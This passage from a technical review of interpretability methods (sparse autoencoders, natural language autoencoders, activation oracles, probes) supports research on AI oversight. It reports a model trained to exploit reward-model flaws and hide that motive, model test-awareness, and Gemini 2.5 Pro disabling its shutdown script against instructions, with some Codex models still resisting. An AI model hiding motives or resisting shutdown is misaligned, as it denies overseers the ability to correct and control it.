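| Directions for $a$ and $b$ | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Directions for the sum and the difference | 1.50 | 1.20 |

The sparsity penalty favours the directions for $a$ and $b$ if the bits are independent, but the sum and the difference if they usually agree. The network is the same in both cases and outputs $a$. The objective depends on how often each activation occurs, not on what later layers do.

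Real autoencoders face many more possibilities, and tests with artificial data suggest that this can make them miss the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who generated data from 128 known features and checked how many an autoencoder found. A TopK autoencoder found 98.4% of them when it could use 20 coefficients per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50, even though extra coefficients make it easier to reconstruct an activation. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the same mistake might go unnoticed there.

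### Equal performance from different features

A language model offers another way to measure an autoencoder's fidelity. The researcher replaces an activation with its reconstruction, lets the network continue, and measures how much worse it predicts the next word. The usual score compares this with blanking the activation completely:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{blank}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{blank}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

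A score of 1 means that the reconstruction did not increase the loss. Blanking an activation can increase the loss enormously, so even a poor reconstruction may score well. Suppose the loss is normally 2 bits per word and rises to 12 when the researcher blanks the activation. A score of 0.99 then means a loss of 2.1 bits, which may be a substantial increase for a good language model.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked whether autoencoders that perform equally well also find the same features. They trained four designs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from three language models and compared the results with autoencoders trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same so only the amount of data changed.

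By the usual measure, one standard autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B scored almost as well after training on 5 million activations (0.993) as after 500 million (0.995). However, it was not a very concise copy, since it used about 1,300 features or more for each activation. Scores on other tests, such as removing a spurious correlation or making the model forget a subject, showed no steady trend as the amount of training data increased.

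To compare the features themselves, Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature in the smaller run with one in the 500-million run, so as to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once with the directions that detect features and once with the dictionary directions that rebuild activations. They counted a strict match if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. For Gemma-2-2B they found:

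| Design | Training activations (millions) | Same partner both times (%) | Strict match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU | 25 | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| ReLU | 50 | 85.3 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| BatchTopK | 50 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

The strict matches are more reliable than the looser ones. One looser pair matched a feature from the 5-million run, automatically described as responding to words about medicine, particularly cancer, with a feature described in terms of mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both features responded to comparative words, such as those before "than".

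So a good reconstruction score does not guarantee the same features. The table is weaker evidence that small datasets cause the difference. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and found that they learned substantially different features. Two runs with 500 million activations each might also learn many different features. Without comparing two such runs, it is hard to say how far 28.9% is below what is possible. The steady rise with more data is more informative, because the method and the threshold stayed the same.

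Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of a reduced-data run and a full-data run will converge if four conditions hold. The most demanding is that the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. In the two-bit example, this condition would fail if the bits agreed slightly more often than chance, because the two dictionaries would then score equally well on the objective.

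An autoencoder may have found something real even if its features are unstable. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional spaces that recur. For example, two runs might find the same plane within the activations but different directions in it. A researcher could then make claims about the plane with some confidence, but should not name one of the directions and treat it as a part of the network.

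### Error terms

A researcher who edits a feature has to decide what to do with the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Putting the edited reconstruction straight into the network also deletes that part, so any change in the output might come from the deletion. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the missing part back. If $h$ is the activation, $D$ the dictionary, and $z$ and $z'$ the coefficients before and after the edit, the new activation is

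$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

Adding back the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct means that only the edit can affect the output. But that part may contain some of the feature being edited. If the autoencoder returns 1.8 for a feature of strength 2, setting the coefficient to zero still leaves 0.2 of the feature.

Anthropic applied a similar idea to whole networks in its 2025 work on circuit tracing. It built replacement models, in which easier-to-read parts stand in for some of the original components, and used error terms to make up for the differences. These parts can be transcoders. A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, so it copies a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself.

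The error term makes the replacement match the original exactly on the input under study, which can mislead because the match may fail when the input changes. Suppose a component multiplies two numbers and its stand-in is again $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. On the input $(2, 2)$, the component outputs 4 and the stand-in outputs 3, so the error term is 1 and the total is correct. If the researcher keeps the error term fixed and raises $x_1$ to 3, the replacement outputs 5 and the component outputs 6. If $x_1$ is instead lowered to $-1$, the replacement outputs 1 and the component outputs $-2$.

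Agreement that includes the error term is therefore no evidence of fidelity. The informative measurements are how often the replacement agrees with the network without error terms, and whether it predicts the effects of interventions when the error terms stay fixed. A large error term is also a warning, because it represents computation that nobody has explained. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post giving one OpenAI researcher's personal view, describes circuit tracing as giving up some rigour to work on the most capable models.

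### Perfect on familiar data

A stand-in for a network's internals can also fail on new inputs, even if it is flawless on every input that anyone has checked. Suppose a researcher has recorded the mixed-up two-bit network only on inputs where $a$ and $b$ agree. The recorded activations are $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$. The second number never changes, so it seems safe to drop it, and people often simplify activations by dropping directions along which they hardly vary. The simplified network then outputs half of the first number, which is

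$$\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

On the recorded inputs, the simplified version's output equals $a$, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 for both the activations and the outputs. The original outputs 1 when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and 0 when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The simplified version outputs one half in both cases because it dropped the only direction that separated them.

Friedman and colleagues reported this kind of failure in trained networks. Simplified models matched a network on familiar data but differed from it on new data. In the two-bit example, the researcher could have revealed the failure by intervening on a familiar input. Raising the second number from 0 to 1 would have raised the original's output by one half, while the simplified version has no second number to raise. Testing on more data of the same kind would not have revealed the failure, because the second number is constant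 in that data too.

This failure comes from the choice of inputs, and more varied inputs would fix it. It is harder to fix in a language model because nobody can list every kind of text the model may receive. Researchers have to guess which neglected directions might matter later, and they can test only some of them.

### Networks built to be read

Rudin advised building a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried something similar by training transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Each unit in these weight-sparse transformers has only a few connections, while a unit in an ordinary transformer may draw on nearly every number in the layer below. The sparsity lets a person trace a behaviour back through the network.

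*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares these networks with an ordinary network that completes the sentences about two people and a gift. In 2022, researchers explained this behaviour with a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that is supposed to produce it. The circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and the account left out the MLP layers. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the OpenAI team found circuits in its sparse networks with only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. According to the post, a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

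A small circuit is useful only if the rest of the network doesn't matter. The team tested this by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value and checking whether the behaviour survived. They averaged over all kinds of training text, which is a stricter test than averaging over examples of the task. In every sentence about a gift, the right answer is a person's name, so an average over such sentences could still push the network towards outputting a name, and that effect would be wrongly attributed to the circuit. An average over all text carries much less information about the answer.

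The post acknowledges that this is weaker than the strictest available test, causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. It also says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures researchers can devise. Randomly chosen units in the sparse networks are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, so success on a few behaviours does not mean that people can interpret the whole network.

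Sparsity also limits capability. Sparse networks are a subset of all networks, so the best sparse network of a given size cannot beat the best ordinary network of that size. Researchers therefore have to trade capability against smaller circuits. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights cannot make the best option worse, because the larger network has room for a copy of the smaller one. But these arguments concern the best possible networks, and how much capability is lost in practice, and how far scale can reduce that loss, depends on the networks that training produces.

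The sparse transformers are new networks, so understanding them may not explain a network that already exists. A new network may produce the same behaviour in a different way, just as a linear model could reproduce COMPAS scores by using race. The post says this makes the comparison with the 2022 circuit harder, but its guess is that researchers will be able to extend the method to existing networks. One proposal is to train bridges that translate between the activations of a sparse network and an ordinary one, for a narrow range of inputs. Like other learned maps, a bridge could do some of the computation itself, so researchers would have to check that changing a variable in the sparse network and carrying the change across the bridge has the predicted effect on the ordinary network, including on inputs not used to train the bridge.

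## Whether a description that predicts activations is true

A stand-in can also be a description in plain English. Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from unlabeled directions, so someone still has to work out what each direction means. Other methods start with a written description and score it by how well a second model can predict activations from it. A high score shows that the description carries information about the activations, but a false description can do that too.

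### Grading explanations by simulation

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automatically labelled individual units, or neurons, in GPT-2. One language model was given text on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. A simulator, given only the explanation and some text, then predicted how active the neuron would be at each word. The explanation's score was the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

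Suppose a neuron's activations on "the", "of", "doctor" and "surgeon" are 0, 0, 4 and 8. Given the explanation "words for medical jobs", a simulator might guess 0, 0, 6 and 6, which has a correlation of 0.90 with the real activations. It could make the same guesses from "words for jobs", because the only jobs in the sample are medical. Text that mentions a plumber would distinguish the two explanations.

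Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Bills and colleagues knew a good score might reflect something that merely correlates with what the unit does. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested these explanations more strictly, checking whether a neuron responded to everything its explanation covered and nothing else, and whether changing the neuron affected how the network handled the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect.

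### From an activation to text and back

Simulation scores one unit at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a whole activation. Their natural language autoencoder compresses the activation into a few lines of English, then tries to recover it from the text alone.

The system consists of two modified copies of the network under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The researchers insert the activation $h$, multiplied by a constant, in place of the numbers that would normally represent one word of the prompt. The verbaliser then writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It receives $z$ inside another fixed prompt,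 and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last word into $R(z)$, an estimate of $h$.

Training minimises the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

after scaling every activation to length 1. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the mean.

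The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The team trains the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, because its words are separate choices and the error cannot be propagated back through them. In the version for publicly available models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to smaller errors. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its initial style.

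That initial style comes from a warm start. A plain copy of the network responds with nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The team therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 truncated pieces of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one ended. Claude's descriptions were guesses, since it saw the text but not the activations. The team then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

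With the warm start alone, the fraction of variance explained was usually 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the score went up. The objective rewards any text the reconstructor can use, whether or not a person can read it.

### Changing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the network's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the explanation mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor. They then steered the model along the difference:

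$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses made little sense.

This is good evidence that the words about a rabbit correspond to something that influences the rhyme. It provides little evidence about the rest of the explanation, which included lines of verse that were not in the prompt. Those lines were nearly the same in both versions, so most of their contribution to $\Delta$ probably cancelled out.

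Adding a direction for "mouse" might also make the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context, without changing a plan. Another experiment partly addresses this concern. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers brought a penalty. Steering along the difference between the two versions made odd answers much more common, even though the edit only replaced words about reward. But the model's behaviour on this prompt depended on small details, and the result did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

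### Finding a hidden motive

An auditing game provided a test with a known answer. Researchers trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to discover this motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor with the explanations succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the target's training data. Without the explanations, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

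That is an improvement on a hard task, though the auditor still failed most of the time. The result also depended on choosing the right layer. Explanations of a later layer mentioned particular flaws but not reward models. The team chose the earlier layer because previous research had found a relevant feature there, and auditors of an unfamiliar model would not have such research to guide them.

It is also unclear whether the information came from the activation. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained the same secret, and it could have added that secret to its explanation of an activation that did not contain it. This matters to someone who wants to know what the activation contains, though hardly to an auditor who only wants to find the motive.

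### How often the explanations are wrong

To measure errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the Opus 4.6 version to ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text. The text supported 64% of claims about its general themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were often related to the subject. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

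The error rate stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Repetition was a better sign of truth, since claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

The team advises users to read the explanations for themes, treat them as hypotheses and check them by other methods. They acknowledge that the verbaliser is a black box and may make inferences that go beyond the activation. A network may also store information that no verbaliser can put into words. Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens (short pieces of text), which rules out explaining every word of a long transcript.

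These error rates are all for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about what the network does with that text.

### Training on deliberate falsehoods

If a good reconstruction required true descriptions, a natural language autoencoder that started from false ones would have to correct them to score well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) discusses a 2026 experiment in which Zhang and Turner tested this. They used Anthropic's code to train several natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and changed only the instructions for Claude's initial guesses. For one version, they told Claude to identify the features a language model would use and then write related nonsense with every statement false.

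After training, Zhang and Turner ran both versions on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each one on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, because nobody knows which claims are true of the computation.

| Initial descriptions | FVE after the warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start (%) | Plausible claims at the end (%) |
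|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but 99.3% of the claims from the false start were still implausible at the end of training. In the normal version, reconstruction improved while the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

Training did remove some kinds of bad text. In another version, every initial description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared before step 100 of about 780. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, the share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Zhang and Turner limited explanations to 150 tokens, so repeating the same claim for every activation wasted space. A false claim that varies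 with the activation can still help the reconstructor, and training does not penalize it when it does.

### How false text can carry information

Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true details may be enough to predict activations. Even when Claude wrote falsehoods as instructed, it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. Claude wrote in one description that the word "wheat" closed a digression about Japanese pottery. The text was an advertisement for a textile workshop, but the description still gave the reconstructor the correct final word. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner trained a version only on the last paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which concerns the final word. This version reached 0.67 with fewer training steps, so most of the score may come from that paragraph.

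They also suggest that the falsehoods follow a pattern. Claude's nonsense was related to the text, and different texts may have led it to different kinds of nonsense. A reconstructor could learn these associations and use them to work backwards from the nonsense.

Suppose a verbaliser for the two-bit network always gets both bits wrong, so that it describes the activation $(1, 0)$ as "the first bit is 0 and the second is 1". A reconstructor trained with it would learn to reverse both values. The fraction of variance explained would then be exactly 1, even though every claim in the descriptions would be false.

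If most of the score comes from a few quoted words, it still reflects true information, but the surrounding text gets undeserved credit. If the falsehoods themselves carry the information, a reader who takes them literally will be misled about what the reconstructor has recovered. Researchers could learn more about which is happening by masking the quoted words in the false explanations and measuring the score again.

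The experiment used one small model, fewer training documents than Anthropic's main run on the same model (20,000 instead of 100,000), and a language model as the judge. Denamganaï notes that Zhang and Turner did not examine the judge's accuracy. Anthropic's explanations for Opus 4.6 were much more often true, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. But the Opus version had a lower fraction of variance explained, at 0.61, than either version in the table. This score therefore does not rank the systems by how often their explanations are true, even without the deliberately false start.

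### Picking out an activation

A high score shows that the text, together with its particular reconstructor, contains enough information to narrow down which activation it came from. Denamganaï tested how much more the released version for Qwen2.5-7B provides. He scored each description by how close its reconstruction came to the true activation, and compared the verbaliser's own explanation with alternatives. It scored higher than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", in 60.2% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. With only 35 conversations, the 95% interval for that figure runs from 47% to 73%.

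A false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Both increases were small compared with the reconstructor's existing error of about 22 degrees.

There is a weakness in this comparison, because it assumes that the verbaliser's original explanation is true. Zhang and Turner's figures make that doubtful for this model. Suppose that only one in five of the altered claims had been true to begin with, and that the reconstructor always preferred a true claim to a false one but chose at random between two false ones. The original would then win

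$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$$

of the comparisons, which is what Denamganaï found. The experiment therefore cannot separate a reconstructor that is insensitive to truth from a verbaliser that seldom provides any. A person who relies on the explanations has a problem in both cases.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took explanations of activations from the same Qwen model and replaced 1,517 specific claims in them with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The 2% is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations hardly changed the score, but masking their content words destroyed it, which suggests that the score depended on the general subject.

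In small artificial tasks where Dingeto knew every fact, standard training produced private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depends on, in all five runs. Swapping in a separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes, because the reconstruction then no longer depended much on the false wording but still depended on true claims.

For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes, because paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French barely lowered the score. The information is therefore unlikely to lie in odd choices of words. The explanations could still contain falsehoods that follow a pattern, since translation preserves the content of a false claim. In the two-bit example, "the first bit is 0" would be just as false in French, and a reconstructor that reads French could reverse it just as easily.

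### Activation oracles

Another way to get English out of an activation is to ask questions about it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, so training rewards correct answers directly. Denamganaï cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a network and appeared nowhere in the conversation.

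But researchers can supply known answers for only some questions, and the oracle has to generalise to the rest. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. They also found the oracles' errors harder to recognise than the verbaliser's, because a question suggests what a plausible answer would be. An oracle can answer "Does the model think the user is Russian?" by guessing, whereas a verbaliser that mentions Russian does so without a hint from the question.

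An oracle's correct answers can also mislead. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and invented details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle infers the text near the activation and paraphrases it. An oracle's answer is good evidence about the network's internal state only if a reader could not have given the same answer from the text alone.

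### What independent checks add

An explanation can be good enough to reconstruct the activations and still fail a check that doesn't depend on reconstruction. One of the most useful checks of this kind came after an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian and other languages. The explanations mentioned the foreign language long before the reply began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data. They found evidence in that data, where someone had translated the prompts of some examples into English but left the replies in their original language.

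Claims about what a network believes are harder to check. Anthropic reports that the explanations suggested Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The team had no record of Claude's beliefs to compare this with, so they tested how the measured rate responded to changes. Steering Claude towards awareness of testing raised the rate, and rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

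Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that calling it a belief goes further than the evidence, because a state that only tracked artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. They divide an explanation into a part that identifies a state and a part that describes its role. For example, in "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news", the first part could be enough to reconstruct the activations, so the second could be false without lowering the score.

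One proposed check is to edit the description's claim about the role and run both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it does change, researchers can steer the network along the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. This would make the method of the rhyme experiment a routine check.

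Probes are an easier way to check claims about content. Dingeto trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, so that chosen facts stayed decodable from its activations. Independent probes could detect false claims about those facts, even after an adversary edited the explanations to improve their reconstruction score. This works only for facts that someone chose in advance, and a probe cannot show that the network uses them.

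Šekrst and Geld argue that there may be no independent check for the hidden aims that auditors most want to find, because nobody planted those aims. That seems too pessimistic, since rival descriptions of a state often imply different behaviour. Suppose one description is that a state represents a suspicion of being tested, and another is that it represents only the format of a benchmark. Researchers could put genuine requests into benchmark format, disguise tests as ordinary requests, and record when the state appears. They could also steer against the state to see whether the network behaves differently.

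## Whether understanding a network helps to predict it on unfamiliar inputs

If understanding a network helps to predict it, it should help most on inputs unlike the training data. For example, someone who knows that the two-bit network outputs the first stored number can predict its output when $a$ and $b$ differ, even after seeing it run only on inputs where they are equal. Nobody understands a large language model that completely, and researchers disagree about how much a partial understanding helps.

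### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by a Google DeepMind team in December 2025, describes reverse-engineering networks almost completely as far out of reach, partly because sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing. The team had once hoped to achieve this, but now starts with an intermediate goal that would help make future AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probes and reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and develop new methods only if these fail. They would also judge reverse-engineering by its results on tasks.

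Explanations still have a place in this programme, because a proxy task can be a prediction. The team gives an example from its work on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that asking for the next problem would get it shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. If so, telling it which instruction took precedence should end the resistance. When the team added this to the prompt, the model complied every time.

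The explanation correctly predicted what Gemini would do with a new prompt, but it did not apply to every other model. The research group Palisade found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, from the same month, defends the older goal by comparing it to debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by making the program print a few values, running it again and guessing. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. The post also describes people who fix broken software by changing settings until it works, without knowing why the fix worked, so they can't tell when it will stop working. Future AI may be very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of foreseeing which differences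 will break it.

One of the ambitious camp's tests is to replace a network's activations with activations simulated from written explanations, and check whether the network still performs as well. Tests like this measure how complete an explanation is, whereas the pragmatic camp measures what someone can do with it.

A commenter on the post objects that completeness is unattainable even for a single question. Being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might invalidate it, which requires knowing the whole network. The commenter doubts that the aim should still be called "ambitious" if it is only to give more robust answers than simpler methods do.

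This is a good argument against certainty, but a debugger doesn't provide certainty either. The harder problem is that a partial account may fail where people most need it. Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks have some understandable structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. An account of the understandable part could work well on familiar inputs but not reveal when an unfamiliar one will trigger the heuristics.

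### A prediction about readable probes

Google DeepMind's pragmatic team changed direction after a prediction failed. The team had expected readable probes, which use only a few features of a sparse autoencoder, to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs than linear probes on raw activations. A linear probe on raw activations can pick up any pattern that happens to go with the label in the training data. If the autoencoder's features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should depend more on the concept and less on coincidental patterns.

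Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested this by training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. On inputs unlike the training data, sparse-autoencoder probes did worse than linear probes. The team gave its research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because of this result.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded the activation of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the end of each text and ran it through a sparse autoencoder. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic-regression probe on them. The competing methods were logistic regression,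 logistic regression on fewer dimensions, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network, all using the raw activations.

To make the comparison fair, they imagined two researchers, one with only the ordinary methods and one who also has the sparse-autoencoder probes. For each task, each researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, then measures it on separate test data. This keeps the second researcher from benefiting by luck, as would happen if they trained many probes and reported the one that did best on the test data.

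The score, AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for sparse-autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Two researchers | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in the average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Two researchers | No average gain |
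| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Two researchers | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | Directly against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Directly against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and were therefore a poor guide to which method to choose. The shifted texts included translations, some texts with altered names, and some with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

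When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best sparse-autoencoder probe directly with the best ordinary method, the probe did worse on average. So having more methods to choose from doesn't explain the result, although it can do harm because some methods may do well on the validation data by chance.

They also examined why an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had slightly favoured sparse autoencoders. That study used a single dataset, and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the end. On 60 of the tasks, using the highest value raised the share that sparse-autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the end of the text. When they could use the whole text too, by learning which words to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this research, describes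 how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong ordinary method to compare them with.

Some results favor sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team cites Nguyen and colleagues, whose sparse-autoencoder probes seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Gallifant and colleagues, who found an advantage on safety-related tasks, but in comparison with ordinary probes that read only one position in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect set of features might help only a little, because a linear probe may already find the right direction. The evidence is therefore strong that current sparse autoencoders seldom improve probes for known concepts, but weaker on whether their features are real.

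### A feature that only knew English

In one failure, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, automatically described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text.

The researchers first suspected that the probe was also relying on irrelevant features. They had one language model describe the probe's eight features and another rank them by relevance. Using only the most relevant feature raised the score on shifted inputs by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on a second, far less than the shift had lowered it. Then they translated "living room" into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

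So the description was wrong, or at least far too broad. A narrower one, "the English phrase 'living room'", would have fitted the training data equally well and predicted the failure. In this case, an accurate explanation would have been very useful on unfamiliar inputs, but nobody had one until the probe had failed. A few translations would have been enough to check the original description against other languages beforehand, which is the kind of test that proponents of the pragmatic programme call for.

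### New combinations of familiar concepts

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar concepts in a new way. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail on such inputs because of how networks store concepts. A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few of them are present at a time. This is called superposition.

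Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$, and the layer stores three concepts along the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. At most two concepts are ever present together, and the activation is the sum of their directions. A linear probe for concept 1 is trained on two activations, $(1,1)$ for concepts 1 and 2 together and $(-1,0)$ for concepts 2 and 3 together, so the training data never combine concepts 1 and 3. The probe that separates these activations by the widest margin classifies concept 1 as present when $2h_1 + h_2 - \tfrac12$ is positive.

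| Concepts present | Activation | In the training data? | Probe's score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $(1, 1)$ | Yes | 2.5 | Concept 1 present |
| 2 and 3 | $(-1, 0)$ | Yes | −2.5 | Concept 1 absent |
| 1 and 3 | $(0, -1)$ | No | −1.5 | Concept 1 absent (wrong) |

The probe fits the training data perfectly but gets the new combination wrong. Someone who knows the three directions can identify the concepts in it without more data, because $(0,-1)$ is $(1,0) + (-1,-1)$ and no other combination of at most two concepts produces it.

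A different linear probe, such as one that outputs "yes" when $h_1$ is above $-\tfrac12$, would get all three rows right. But if concepts vary in strength, no linear probe can always determine whether concept 1 is above half strength. It would have to output "yes" at $(0.6, 1)$, where concept 1 has strength 0.6 and concept 2 has strength 1, and at $(-0.4, -1)$, where concept 1 has strength 0.6 and concept 3 has strength 1. A linear probe that outputs "yes" at two points also does so everywhere between them, including their midpoint $(0.1, 0)$, where concept 1 has a strength of only 0.1.

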